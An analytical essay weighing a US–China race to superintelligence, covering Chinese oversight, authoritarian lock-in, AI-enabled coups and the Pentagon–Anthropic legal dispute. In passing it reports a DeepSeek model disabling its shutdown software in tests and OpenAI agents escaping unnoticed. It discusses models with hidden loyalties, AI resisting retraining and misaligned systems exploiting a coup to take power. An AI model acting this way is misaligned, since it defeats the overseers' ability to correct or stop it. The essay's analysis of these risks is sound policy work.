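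The companies are more ambitious. In leaked remarks to investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI, which is also Moonshot's goal. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive is an exception. AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)* quotes him as saying that AGI is only a starting point, and that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself.

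These ambitions may not lead to the sudden jump that many Americans expect. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI developing through robots that learn from the physical world. That would give officials more time to notice a danger. But a model that trains itself would not need robots, and Z.ai's plans sound much closer to the American idea.

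Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence therefore describes the state better than the companies. A government that isn't pursuing superintelligence has less reason to push developers past warning signs. But it may also fail to recognise those signs, because a government that treats AI as infrastructure is unlikely to look for evidence that a system has goals of its own.

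### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article that, according to jacquesthibs, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Readers disagree about how significant the article is. Some take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI rapidly improving itself. The warning about human survival is alarming in either translation. But the article did not call for anyone to slow down, which limits its significance more than the ambiguous phrase does.

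*Qiushi* also publishes many enthusiastic articles about AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of the state research academy CAICT, called faster development of AI a strategic question for China in an article from issue 10 of 2026. Guo, Jia and colleagues wrote in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (2026) that the country had reached the first tier of global AI development and was at a critical moment. An official looking for instructions in the journal could find support for both caution and speed.

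Eleven days after the warning, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should set safety limits nobody may cross. It also called for room for companies to experiment, and proposed starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The commentary built on a July speech in which Xi urged greater awareness of risks and said AI should be safe and controllable. His remarks are official policy, but they are much vaguer than the warning about human survival.

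The November article is still useful evidence that officials can discuss extinction from AI without breaking a taboo, and that some of them have read about it in a journal they are expected to take seriously. It does not show whether anyone has instructions for what to do if a developer reports an intelligence explosion.

### Officials who hide bad news

Leaders can't stop a danger that their subordinates hide from them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing, partly so that local officials could not hide them. When an unknown pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system, as The New York Times later reported. The government did not tell the public that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January 2020. Three days later it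 sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people.

In Wuhan, local officials suppressed early warnings about Covid-19, but the central government had little trouble locking down the city once it decided to act. Something similar could happen with AI. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape might not report it for fear of delaying the company's launch, and the company might keep it quiet to avoid embarrassing the officials who had supported it. Shih says that local governments use borrowed money to invest in start-ups, including some in AI, so a local official might want to protect the government's investment as well as their own career.

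The Chinese state should find AI easier to monitor than disease in one respect, since China has only a few leading AI developers and thousands of hospitals. But OpenAI missed its own agents' escape, and a party official at a Chinese company would probably know less about that company's models than OpenAI's engineers knew about theirs.

Shih himself doesn't think missing information is China's main problem. He says experts have many ways to reach senior officials. Under the zero-COVID policy, China kept strict controls for far too long. Shih blames the policy's mistakes on the party's habit of protecting its power even when its survival is not at stake. He says the party fears, among other things, that scientists will become more independent.

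This weakens his own argument about AI. Stopping a dangerous model would protect the party's power, but the party would have to rely on scientists to judge which models are dangerous, perhaps against the wishes of senior officials. A party that resents depending on experts might want the ability to stop a dangerous model and still ignore the scientists who warn that it needs to.

### Punishing people who warn the public

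In Wuhan, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease in a private chat group, and made him sign a statement saying that he had spread false information. He later died of COVID-19. After widespread public anger, central investigators found that the reprimand was improper and the police withdrew it, but by then the epidemic had spread around the world.

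An employee at a Chinese developer who discovered that a model was dangerous would therefore have good reason to tell the authorities privately and nobody else. That could work if the warning reached an official willing and able to act on it. If it didn't, journalists, courts and opposition politicians would be much less able to help than in the United States.

But Chinese AI researchers can discuss some dangers openly. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that AI might let a few companies control most of the world's resources. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* notes that he broke off a passage about communism because he worried about the censors. The post stayed online, Chinese media covered it sympathetically, and DeepSeek did not ask him to remove it. He also attacked Anthropic, though, which probably made the post easier for officials to tolerate.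 His case is little guide to what would happen to someone who published evidence that DeepSeek had lost control of a model.

### Mistaking obedient speech for control

A model can give every answer the Chinese Communist Party approves of and still pursue goals its developers did not intend. The party might overlook this because it has spent decades controlling what people say and what computers output. *"Magnifica Humanitas" and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the newspaper of the party's training school published an essay arguing that Marxism would help AI develop with the "correct value orientation".

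DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often disabled its shutdown software in Fangcun AI's tests. Tests concerned mainly with political content would not have found this, because a model's answers about Taiwan, for example, don't show how it behaves when somebody tries to switch it off.

In February, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index. He said that training an AI with human feedback, the usual way of giving it human values, would very probably not work on a superintelligence. He thought it better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush into irreversible danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

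The party has had good advice, but its tests do not yet reflect it. Officials could fix this fairly easily by adding a shutdown test to the existing process, just as Sheehan expects them to add tests for cyberattacks. Doing so would be better evidence of concern about loss of control than another article in *Qiushi*.

### Fear of falling behind

Even well-informed leaders might let a dangerous project continue for fear that the United States would get ahead. Shih says Xi cares a great deal about technology, mainly because he wants to beat the Americans. After Amodei proposed slowing down in September, the nationalist newspaper Global Times accused him of having a hidden agenda against China's AI industry, according to Vesti. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does but has no intention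 of slowing its own progress to prevent American accidents.

People inside the companies feel the same fear. Liu, who expects AI to match his specialist programming skills within a year, wrote that he had "no choice" but to join the arms race because other companies would build the same models if he stopped.

Events in 2023, however, suggest that the Chinese state is willing to slow AI companies down. ChatGPT had just shown how capable American models had become, and Chinese companies were desperate to catch up. Yet Sheehan says they held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. These approvals were essentially licences then, though they have since become more like registration. China's government has also been willing to slow the spread of AI to protect jobs, and its reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips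 suggests that it doesn't put speed ahead of everything else.

The delays in 2023 lasted longer than Anthropic's six-week postponement of training its next model, and the Chinese companies had much less choice. But regulators were worried about what chatbots would say, and developers could continue training while they waited. So the episode shows that the party will give up months of progress to deal with a danger it takes seriously, but not that it would take loss of control as seriously as political speech.

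All this evidence also comes from a time when China has been behind in AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If China were about to build superintelligence first, it could not count on finding an American solution to copy, and its leaders would probably believe the Americans were only months behind. They would need to be more cautious than they have been so far, just when caution would be most likely to lose them the lead.

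The estimated risk of a Chinese developer losing control of a system should be lower because of the state's power over companies, but not by much, given the state's record of handling bad news and its focus on speech. On present evidence, neither government's oversight is reliable enough to give its country a clear safety advantage.

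## Permanent authoritarian rule through an aligned superintelligence

Many supporters of the US-first view fear that the Chinese Communist Party could rule permanently if a Chinese developer builds the first superintelligence, can control it and hands it to the party. Modern dictatorships have rarely lasted more than a few generations, so the fear makes sense only if a superintelligence could prevent what usually ends them.

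### What usually ends a dictatorship

Dictators die, and their successors may want something different. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping opened up China's economy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. AI might prevent such changes by helping scientists stop ageing. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because other people remove so many of them first. A leader could instead leave power to an AI that had studied his views closely enough to decide as he would have.

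A dictator's own soldiers and officials often limit his power. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans sometimes refuse. To remove this limit, AI systems and robots would have to replace soldiers, police, censors and administrators. They would also have to obey only the ruler, and not even the engineers who maintained them. That may be the hardest condition to meet. An official who could secretly retrain the army's AI would be as dangerous as a rebellious general and would need fewer accomplices.

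To prevent a popular revolt, the AI would have to find opponents before they could organise. Amodei imagines it reading all the world's electronic messages and listing everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and chatbots could draw on years of conversations with their users to persuade them to be loyal.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI of roughly human ability watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to run one such AI cost about $10 an hour, so watching China's 1.4 billion people would have cost about $120 trillion a year, around six times the size of the Chinese economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After another decade of such declines, the annual cost would be about $20 trillion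 at the slow end of that range and $400 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of the economy, at the fast end. The state could also manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from acquiring very destructive weapons or building a rival power.

Economic failure threatens a regime when it can no longer pay its supporters, or when hungry people blame it. To prevent this, a superintelligence would have to plan production better than past governments did. Effective altruists have debated whether it could. One expects it at least to avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused a huge famine. Another doubts that anyone could centrally plan the much more complicated economy of the future. A third replies that copies of the same AI could run every business, combining local knowledge with loyalty to the centre. If machines also did the work, strikes would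 no longer put pressure on the state, since it wouldn't need its people's labour.

The remaining threat comes from abroad. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years because other countries defeated it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by example, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. The AI would have to deter or defeat foreign armies, and perhaps keep out foreign ideas. It could not do this by controlling China alone, and other countries might have powerful AI too.

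### How a regime could last for millions of years

A government could survive these threats for a century and still be far from permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would have to meet four conditions.

A permanent authoritarian regime would first need to preserve its goals exactly. Past rulers left writings, which later generations reinterpreted, but an institution could store a whole AI mind and ask it about situations that its founders never imagined. Comparing several copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

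The institution would also need AI systems that shared those goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough. An institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods and ban any AI it didn't trust.

Even a loyal AI might change its goals as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions, give them the facts in different orders and take a majority vote. Newly started AIs could supervise those that had been learning longer. If an argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could forbid anyone to think about it, even if that ended progress in philosophy or technology.

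Finally, nobody could be strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and keeps spare copies of everything it needs in many places. An earthquake or an asteroid could then destroy only part of it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and are less sure about alignment and changing goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are assessing whether this is feasible, and don't claim that anyone will probably do it. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies lasting billions of years, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his case was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, although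 mainly for a world that already has a single dominant power.

A China with foreign rivals would find it harder to keep its AI loyal. The tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing. An institution can ensure this by never improving its AI, but a country that did this while its rivals kept improving theirs might soon lose a war. It could instead improve its AI in small steps and have many older AIs check each new one, but those checks would be less certain to work.

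### From decades to permanence

A regime with even a small, constant risk of falling will almost certainly fall eventually. One with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 459 years. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a way round this in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). Rulers who secure their power for a short time can use that time to secure it for longer, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

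Suppose a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year for its first fifty years, and its rulers halve that risk at the start of each fifty-year period after that. The regime then has a 47 per cent chance of surviving its first century and a 37 per cent chance of never falling. If it survived the first century, it would probably last permanently. The rulers could therefore start with an imperfect system, and their opponents would have to act early.

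MacAskill's paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organisation Forethought, lists several developments that could make early choices last for an extremely long time, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, immortal people and the settlement of space. He thinks it "fairly likely" that such events will occur within the lifetimes of people now alive, but adds in a summary of the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, that he isn't very confident. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a power dominating Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. Hanson may be right, but a limit that distant would matter little to people living under such a government.

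### Ruling China, the world and the future

People who warn about permanent Chinese rule may mean that the Chinese Communist Party would rule China permanently, that it would dominate other countries, or that it would control the long-term future. Each would require more than an obedient superintelligence.

| Outcome | What else it requires | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent party rule within China | AI that replaces disloyal people and resists retraining by insiders | A coup through the AI, reform by the leaders, or foreign intervention |
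| Domination of other countries | A decisive strategic advantage and the will to use it | Comparable AI elsewhere, nuclear weapons, or a lack of interest in conquest |
| Control of the long-term future | Lasting dominance, stable goals and control over who settles space | Changing goals, a successful rebellion, or alien civilisations |

Amodei thinks China has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism, because it combines strong AI capabilities, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. This is good evidence that it would use better tools at home, but much weaker evidence about what it would do abroad.

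To dominate the world, China would also have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that powerful AI could deceive the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving its government an obvious moment to retaliate. He expects defences to work only if the defenders have comparable AI, and fears that an intelligence explosion would let the leader pull further and further ahead. If no country pulled ahead, he thinks several autocracies, each too strong for the others to defeat, could repress their own people indefinitely.

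The party could use superintelligence to rule China permanently even if an American developer built it first. A Chinese developer might build its own controlled superintelligence six months later, and the party could use it at home just as if China had finished first. An American win would prevent permanent dictatorship in China only if the United States used its lead to stop the Chinese project or to interfere in how China was governed. Amodei wants democracies to limit autocracies' abuses of AI, and even to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. But that plan is far more aggressive than finishing first, and it would give China's leaders good reason to fear an American lead.

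### Whether an autocracy is a threat to other countries

The writer Nathan Robinson objects that Amodei confuses being autocratic with being aggressive, since autocracy describes how a country treats its own people and does not by itself endanger anyone else. Robinson notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the party's use of AI. He also accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which a country arms to defend itself, its rival thinks it is preparing to attack, and both end up less safe.

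China's record gives Robinson some support. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and even some people who would prefer an American win think it has been less warlike than the United States in recent decades. But it claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking the island by force.

One reply is that repression matters even when it stays inside a country's borders. Anyone who cares about people in China has a reason to worry about an AI that could keep them under one-party rule permanently. But this humanitarian argument doesn't justify telling Americans that they would be next. A government can also spread repression without invading anyone, and Amodei worries about the other autocracies to which China exports surveillance technology.

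China's past restraint may also be a poor guide to how it would act with a decisive strategic advantage. A government that avoids war because it might lose could behave differently once it was sure to win. A party that wanted to rule permanently would also have a defensive reason to dominate its neighbours, because foreign armies or the example of freer countries might bring it down. It could decide that it would never be safe while another country had a comparable AI.

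Yet these arguments about power apply to any government, since a democracy might also try to prevent a dangerous rival from building superintelligence. To show that China would be the greater threat, supporters of the US-first view need to argue that a democracy would restrain its leaders better. Whether it would depends on who would control an American superintelligence. Robinson is therefore right that calling China autocratic doesn't settle the matter, though he underestimates how much a decisive advantage could change a country's behaviour.

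### What Chinese control would be worth

Effective altruists have also debated how good or bad a future under the party would be. Their answers would supply the value *v* in the earlier calculation of whether racing is worthwhile.

One contributor, who prefers an American win, expects the average person's welfare under the party to be fairly high because a superintelligence could make everyone rich. Rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might also have less reason to punish dissent. They could allow free speech and use drones to stop only people who turned violent. But the contributor admits that even secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. Free speech may also be worth little if it can't change the government.

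He considers the persecution of minorities tragic but gives it little weight when judging the long-term future, partly because the state might have assimilated the minorities by then. This reasoning is strange because it implies that the damage matters less the more completely the persecution succeeds. He acknowledges that a future under the party looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

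Other contributors judge the party by what it has done. Since the late 1970s, when the average person in China was poorer than the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, its government has overseen extraordinary growth and eliminated malaria. But Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, and both became democracies. Critics point to the one-child policy as evidence that the party recognises almost no limit on its authority over private life. The policy's effect on population is less clear, because births had already fallen from about 6 per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1977, before the policy began.

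Moral progress may matter more in the very long term. Over recent centuries, many societies have come to care more about women, ethnic minorities and animals. The contributor who expects high welfare under the party thinks most of these changes began in the West. He fears a party-run future would be pleasant but miss most of the value that a freer society could discover. He sees Taiwan's liberal institutions as evidence that the problem is the party's system of government, not Chinese culture. However, the United States also has factory farming, and another contributor points out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West.

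Researchers tested that last point with a survey that asked whether people would want a system that made people who deserve it suffer unbearable pain forever. Between 16 and 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently said yes, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The survey is weak evidence about a party-run future, because the researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the participants, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, and because a dictator could ignore public opinion.

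China's improvement since the 1970s is poor evidence that a locked-in party would improve too. The possibility of reform is the best reason for optimism about Chinese rule, since the party went from the Great Leap Forward to Deng's markets in about twenty years. But those reforms followed Mao's death, and lock-in would remove succession. An immortal Mao, or an AI faithful to him, might never have allowed them.

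These disagreements mix predictions with judgements about what is valuable, and new evidence can settle only the predictions.

| Empirical question | Related moral question |
|---|---|
| Would secure rulers allow more freedom? | How much is freedom worth if nobody can remove the government? |
| Would an AI-run economy make people comfortable? | Does comfort make up for having no political power? |
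| Would moral ideas keep developing under one party? | How much of the future's value depends on new moral ideas? |
| How would the party treat animals, or AIs that could feel? | How much does their welfare count? |

People who agree about everything in the left-hand column could still value Chinese control very differently. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might consider it nearly as good as American control, while someone who thinks most of the future's value depends on free inquiry might consider it only slightly better than extinction. It would be worse than extinction only if it produced more suffering than happiness. The party's record since Mao gives little reason to assume it would, although its treatment of the Uyghurs shows how cruel it can be to people it regards as a threat.

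### Better alignment and worse masters

All these fears about the party assume that its AI obeys. A dictator can't carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that ignores his instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that if developers get better at making AI do what they want, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but catastrophic misuse by the people who control it becomes more likely. They write about AGI but define it as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability, so their argument also covers superintelligence.

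Several alignment techniques work equally well for bad purposes. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. The raters can be anyone, so a government could use its own officials. In representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activity to make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same technique can make it more dishonest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which an AI gives the feedback instead of people, acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

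Some philosophers have argued that aligned AI is dangerous by definition, because it does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that developers could in principle align an AI with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters morally, so that no group is left out for the AI to harm. They are less hopeful about what would happen in practice, because a government could force the designers to retrain such a system, or replace them with people who would. An AI that firmly resisted misuse might refuse the retraining, but many safety researchers want AI to accept correction from humans. An AI that accepted correction from its developers would also accept it from whoever controlled them.

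Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI keeps its owners' present goals even if the owners change their minds. A dynamically aligned AI adjusts as its owners' goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think dynamic alignment makes misuse more likely, because the owners can keep redirecting the AI. A statically aligned AI may eventually become misaligned with its owners. In China, a dynamically aligned AI could keep the party in power but still let a future leader reform the country, while a statically aligned one could preserve Xi Jinping's present ideology even if he stopped believing in it.

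Some policies would reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend less racing, outside assessments before release, mandatory safety reports and clear liability for harm. They think social measures can do more about misuse than about a sudden AI takeover, since no law could restrain a superintelligence that had already escaped human control. But the measures against misuse depend on a government willing to accept limits on its power, and a one-party state that wanted to rule permanently would be the least likely to adopt them.

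The trade-off complicates the case for sharing alignment methods with rival governments. Suppose China is about to build superintelligence, and American research could cut the risk of China losing control of it from 50 to 20 per cent. Sharing the research would raise the chance of a superintelligence under the Communist Party's control from 50 to 80 per cent. Someone who considers party rule bad but better than losing control should still want to share it, as long as this doesn't also help China build superintelligence sooner. Only someone who thinks permanent party rule would be worse than losing control has reason to hope China's alignment work fails.

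## Who would control a superintelligence built in the United States

An American company could build and control a superintelligence without giving voters any say in what it did, though the US-first view often assumes that a system built in a democracy would be under democratic control. Specific people would have to give the system its orders, and there are several candidates for that role.

| Possible controller | What would put the system in its hands |
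|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Holding the only copies of the weights and finishing before officials understand what the company has |
| The president | Taking over the project, or using emergency powers to make the company serve the government |
| The armed forces | Running the system on military networks that the developer cannot reach |
| Congress and the courts | A law, already in force, that requires their consent for certain uses |
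| A group of allied countries | A treaty that divides the computers, the weights or the right to approve orders among several governments |

A company, a president or a general could end up in control without any public debate. Congress, the courts and American allies could share control only if somebody had arranged it in advance, and no US law or treaty appears to provide for this.

The leaders of the company that built a superintelligence might not control it for long, because the government could take over. In one online discussion, a commenter doubts that the government would have let private companies finish the first atomic bomb without taking charge. A takeover would give the president legal authority, but the company's engineers might still be the only people who knew how to retrain the system. Members of the armed forces answer to the president but must refuse plainly unlawful orders,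 which limits the president's power only as long as the president needs them.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

People who try to seize power usually need a lot of help. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union gave up after three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy, and describes three ways it could help.

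Leaders could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation they now need, just as a dictator could use it to replace disloyal soldiers and officials. An elected president wouldn't have to announce this aim, because each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to secretly serve him while appearing to serve customers. The armed forces might then buy robots that passed every security test but later took part in a coup. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Auditors would have the same trouble finding a hidden loyalty as they have finding misalignment.

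Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best models. During an intelligence explosion, a company's internal systems could be far ahead of anything the public, Congress or other companies could use. Whoever controlled those systems would have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could use it to gain power gradually before attempting a coup.

A commenter on the paper points out that a human coup would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to monitor it. So a misaligned system might use the coup to take power for itself.

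Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with a coup and to enforce the rule against everyone, including their own senior staff. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. For governments, they recommend setting principles for their own use of advanced AI and supervising frontier projects more closely. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one disloyal model could not control all of those systems.

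Most of these safeguards need the cooperation of the people they would restrain. A chief executive would have to let auditors look for signs of his own plot, and a president would have to accept an AI that refused some of his orders. Sharing the best models also conflicts with the secrecy needed to protect an American lead, although Congress and the courts could have access without the public getting it.

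### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on the military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

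Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon answered that the president and his appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. His threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

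Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to an agreement.

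Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the law in question, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier needn't be hostile to be a risk, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies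 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

So the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

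### Who had control during the dispute

The Trump administration and Anthropic could both claim to be defending democracy. Trump was elected and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not, but a ban on mass surveillance protects voters from their own government. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a reasonable objection to letting companies set military policy, though allowing all lawful uses is a weak safeguard if the law has not caught up with the technology. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits such as a ban on mass surveillance into law, which would be more democratic than leaving the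 decision to either side.

Anthropic had less practical control than the argument suggested, because its limits existed only on paper. Lin found that once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it to do. If a superintelligence were delivered in the same way, the company's only lasting influence would be the behaviour it had trained into the system. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that even this influence could constrain military operations. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, but the Pentagon might therefore see such a model as another supply chain risk.

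The government could also turn to other companies. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks. Google's contract reportedly allows use for any lawful purpose, but rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for demanding limits much like those it accepted from OpenAI, though the exact wording may differ.

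If only one company had a superintelligence, the government would have no substitute for it. The company could bargain much harder, and the government would have a much stronger reason to use the law to take the system. Hegseth's unused threat to invoke the Defense Production Act is therefore probably a better guide to that situation than the blacklisting.

### Scenarios in which the country matters

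In an online essay, an investor asks who would benefit if the United States beat China to superintelligence. He assumes that the AI obeys at least one human and that its effects are about as large as the Industrial Revolution's, or a little larger. He considers eight ways power might be distributed.

| What happens | Whether it matters which country is first |
|---|---|
| One person uses a superintelligence to rule the world | Depends mainly on that person's character |
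| A superintelligence rules for the benefit of a wide group | No clear difference |
| Several projects reach similar abilities | Being first brings no lasting advantage |
| An AI company becomes a kind of world government, with power in proportion to shares | Somewhat better if American |
| Attack advertisements and foreign manipulation ruin elections | Slightly better if Chinese |
| Elites no longer fear strikes or revolts and abandon democracy | Slightly better if American |
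| People rely on AI for objective advice about policy | Probably little difference |
| AI stays neutral and governments carry on much as before | Clearly better if American |

In the shareholder scenario, he prefers an American company, partly because China mostly prevents foreigners from acquiring voting shares and partly because he trusts American courts more. In the scenario where manipulation ruins elections, China does better because a professional elite runs its government, and he thinks such an elite is harder to manipulate. The sixth scenario relies on the theory that elites originally gave ordinary people the vote to prevent unrest.

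He clearly prefers the United States in only one scenario, which he considers the least likely. He gives no probabilities for the others, so the list can't show how much the country matters overall. He favours the United States at least slightly in three scenarios and China in one, which fits his only minor overall preference for an American win. The list does undermine the common assumption that American institutions would survive unchanged and then direct the superintelligence.

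### Whether leaders differ more than countries

In the scenario where one person rules, the investor argues that personality varies far more within countries than between them. He considers Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan fairly decent but has little confidence in the current leaders of the United States, China or OpenAI. He expects most rulers who aren't psychopaths to use absolute power mainly to help people.

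His evidence is a few impressions, and readers disputed some of them. One pointed out that Deng approved the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The same reader thought Deng allowed more freedom than Xi mostly because Deng had different incentives, since the party needed economic growth to survive. If that is right, it may be hard to predict from a leader's past behaviour what he would do once he no longer needed anybody's support.

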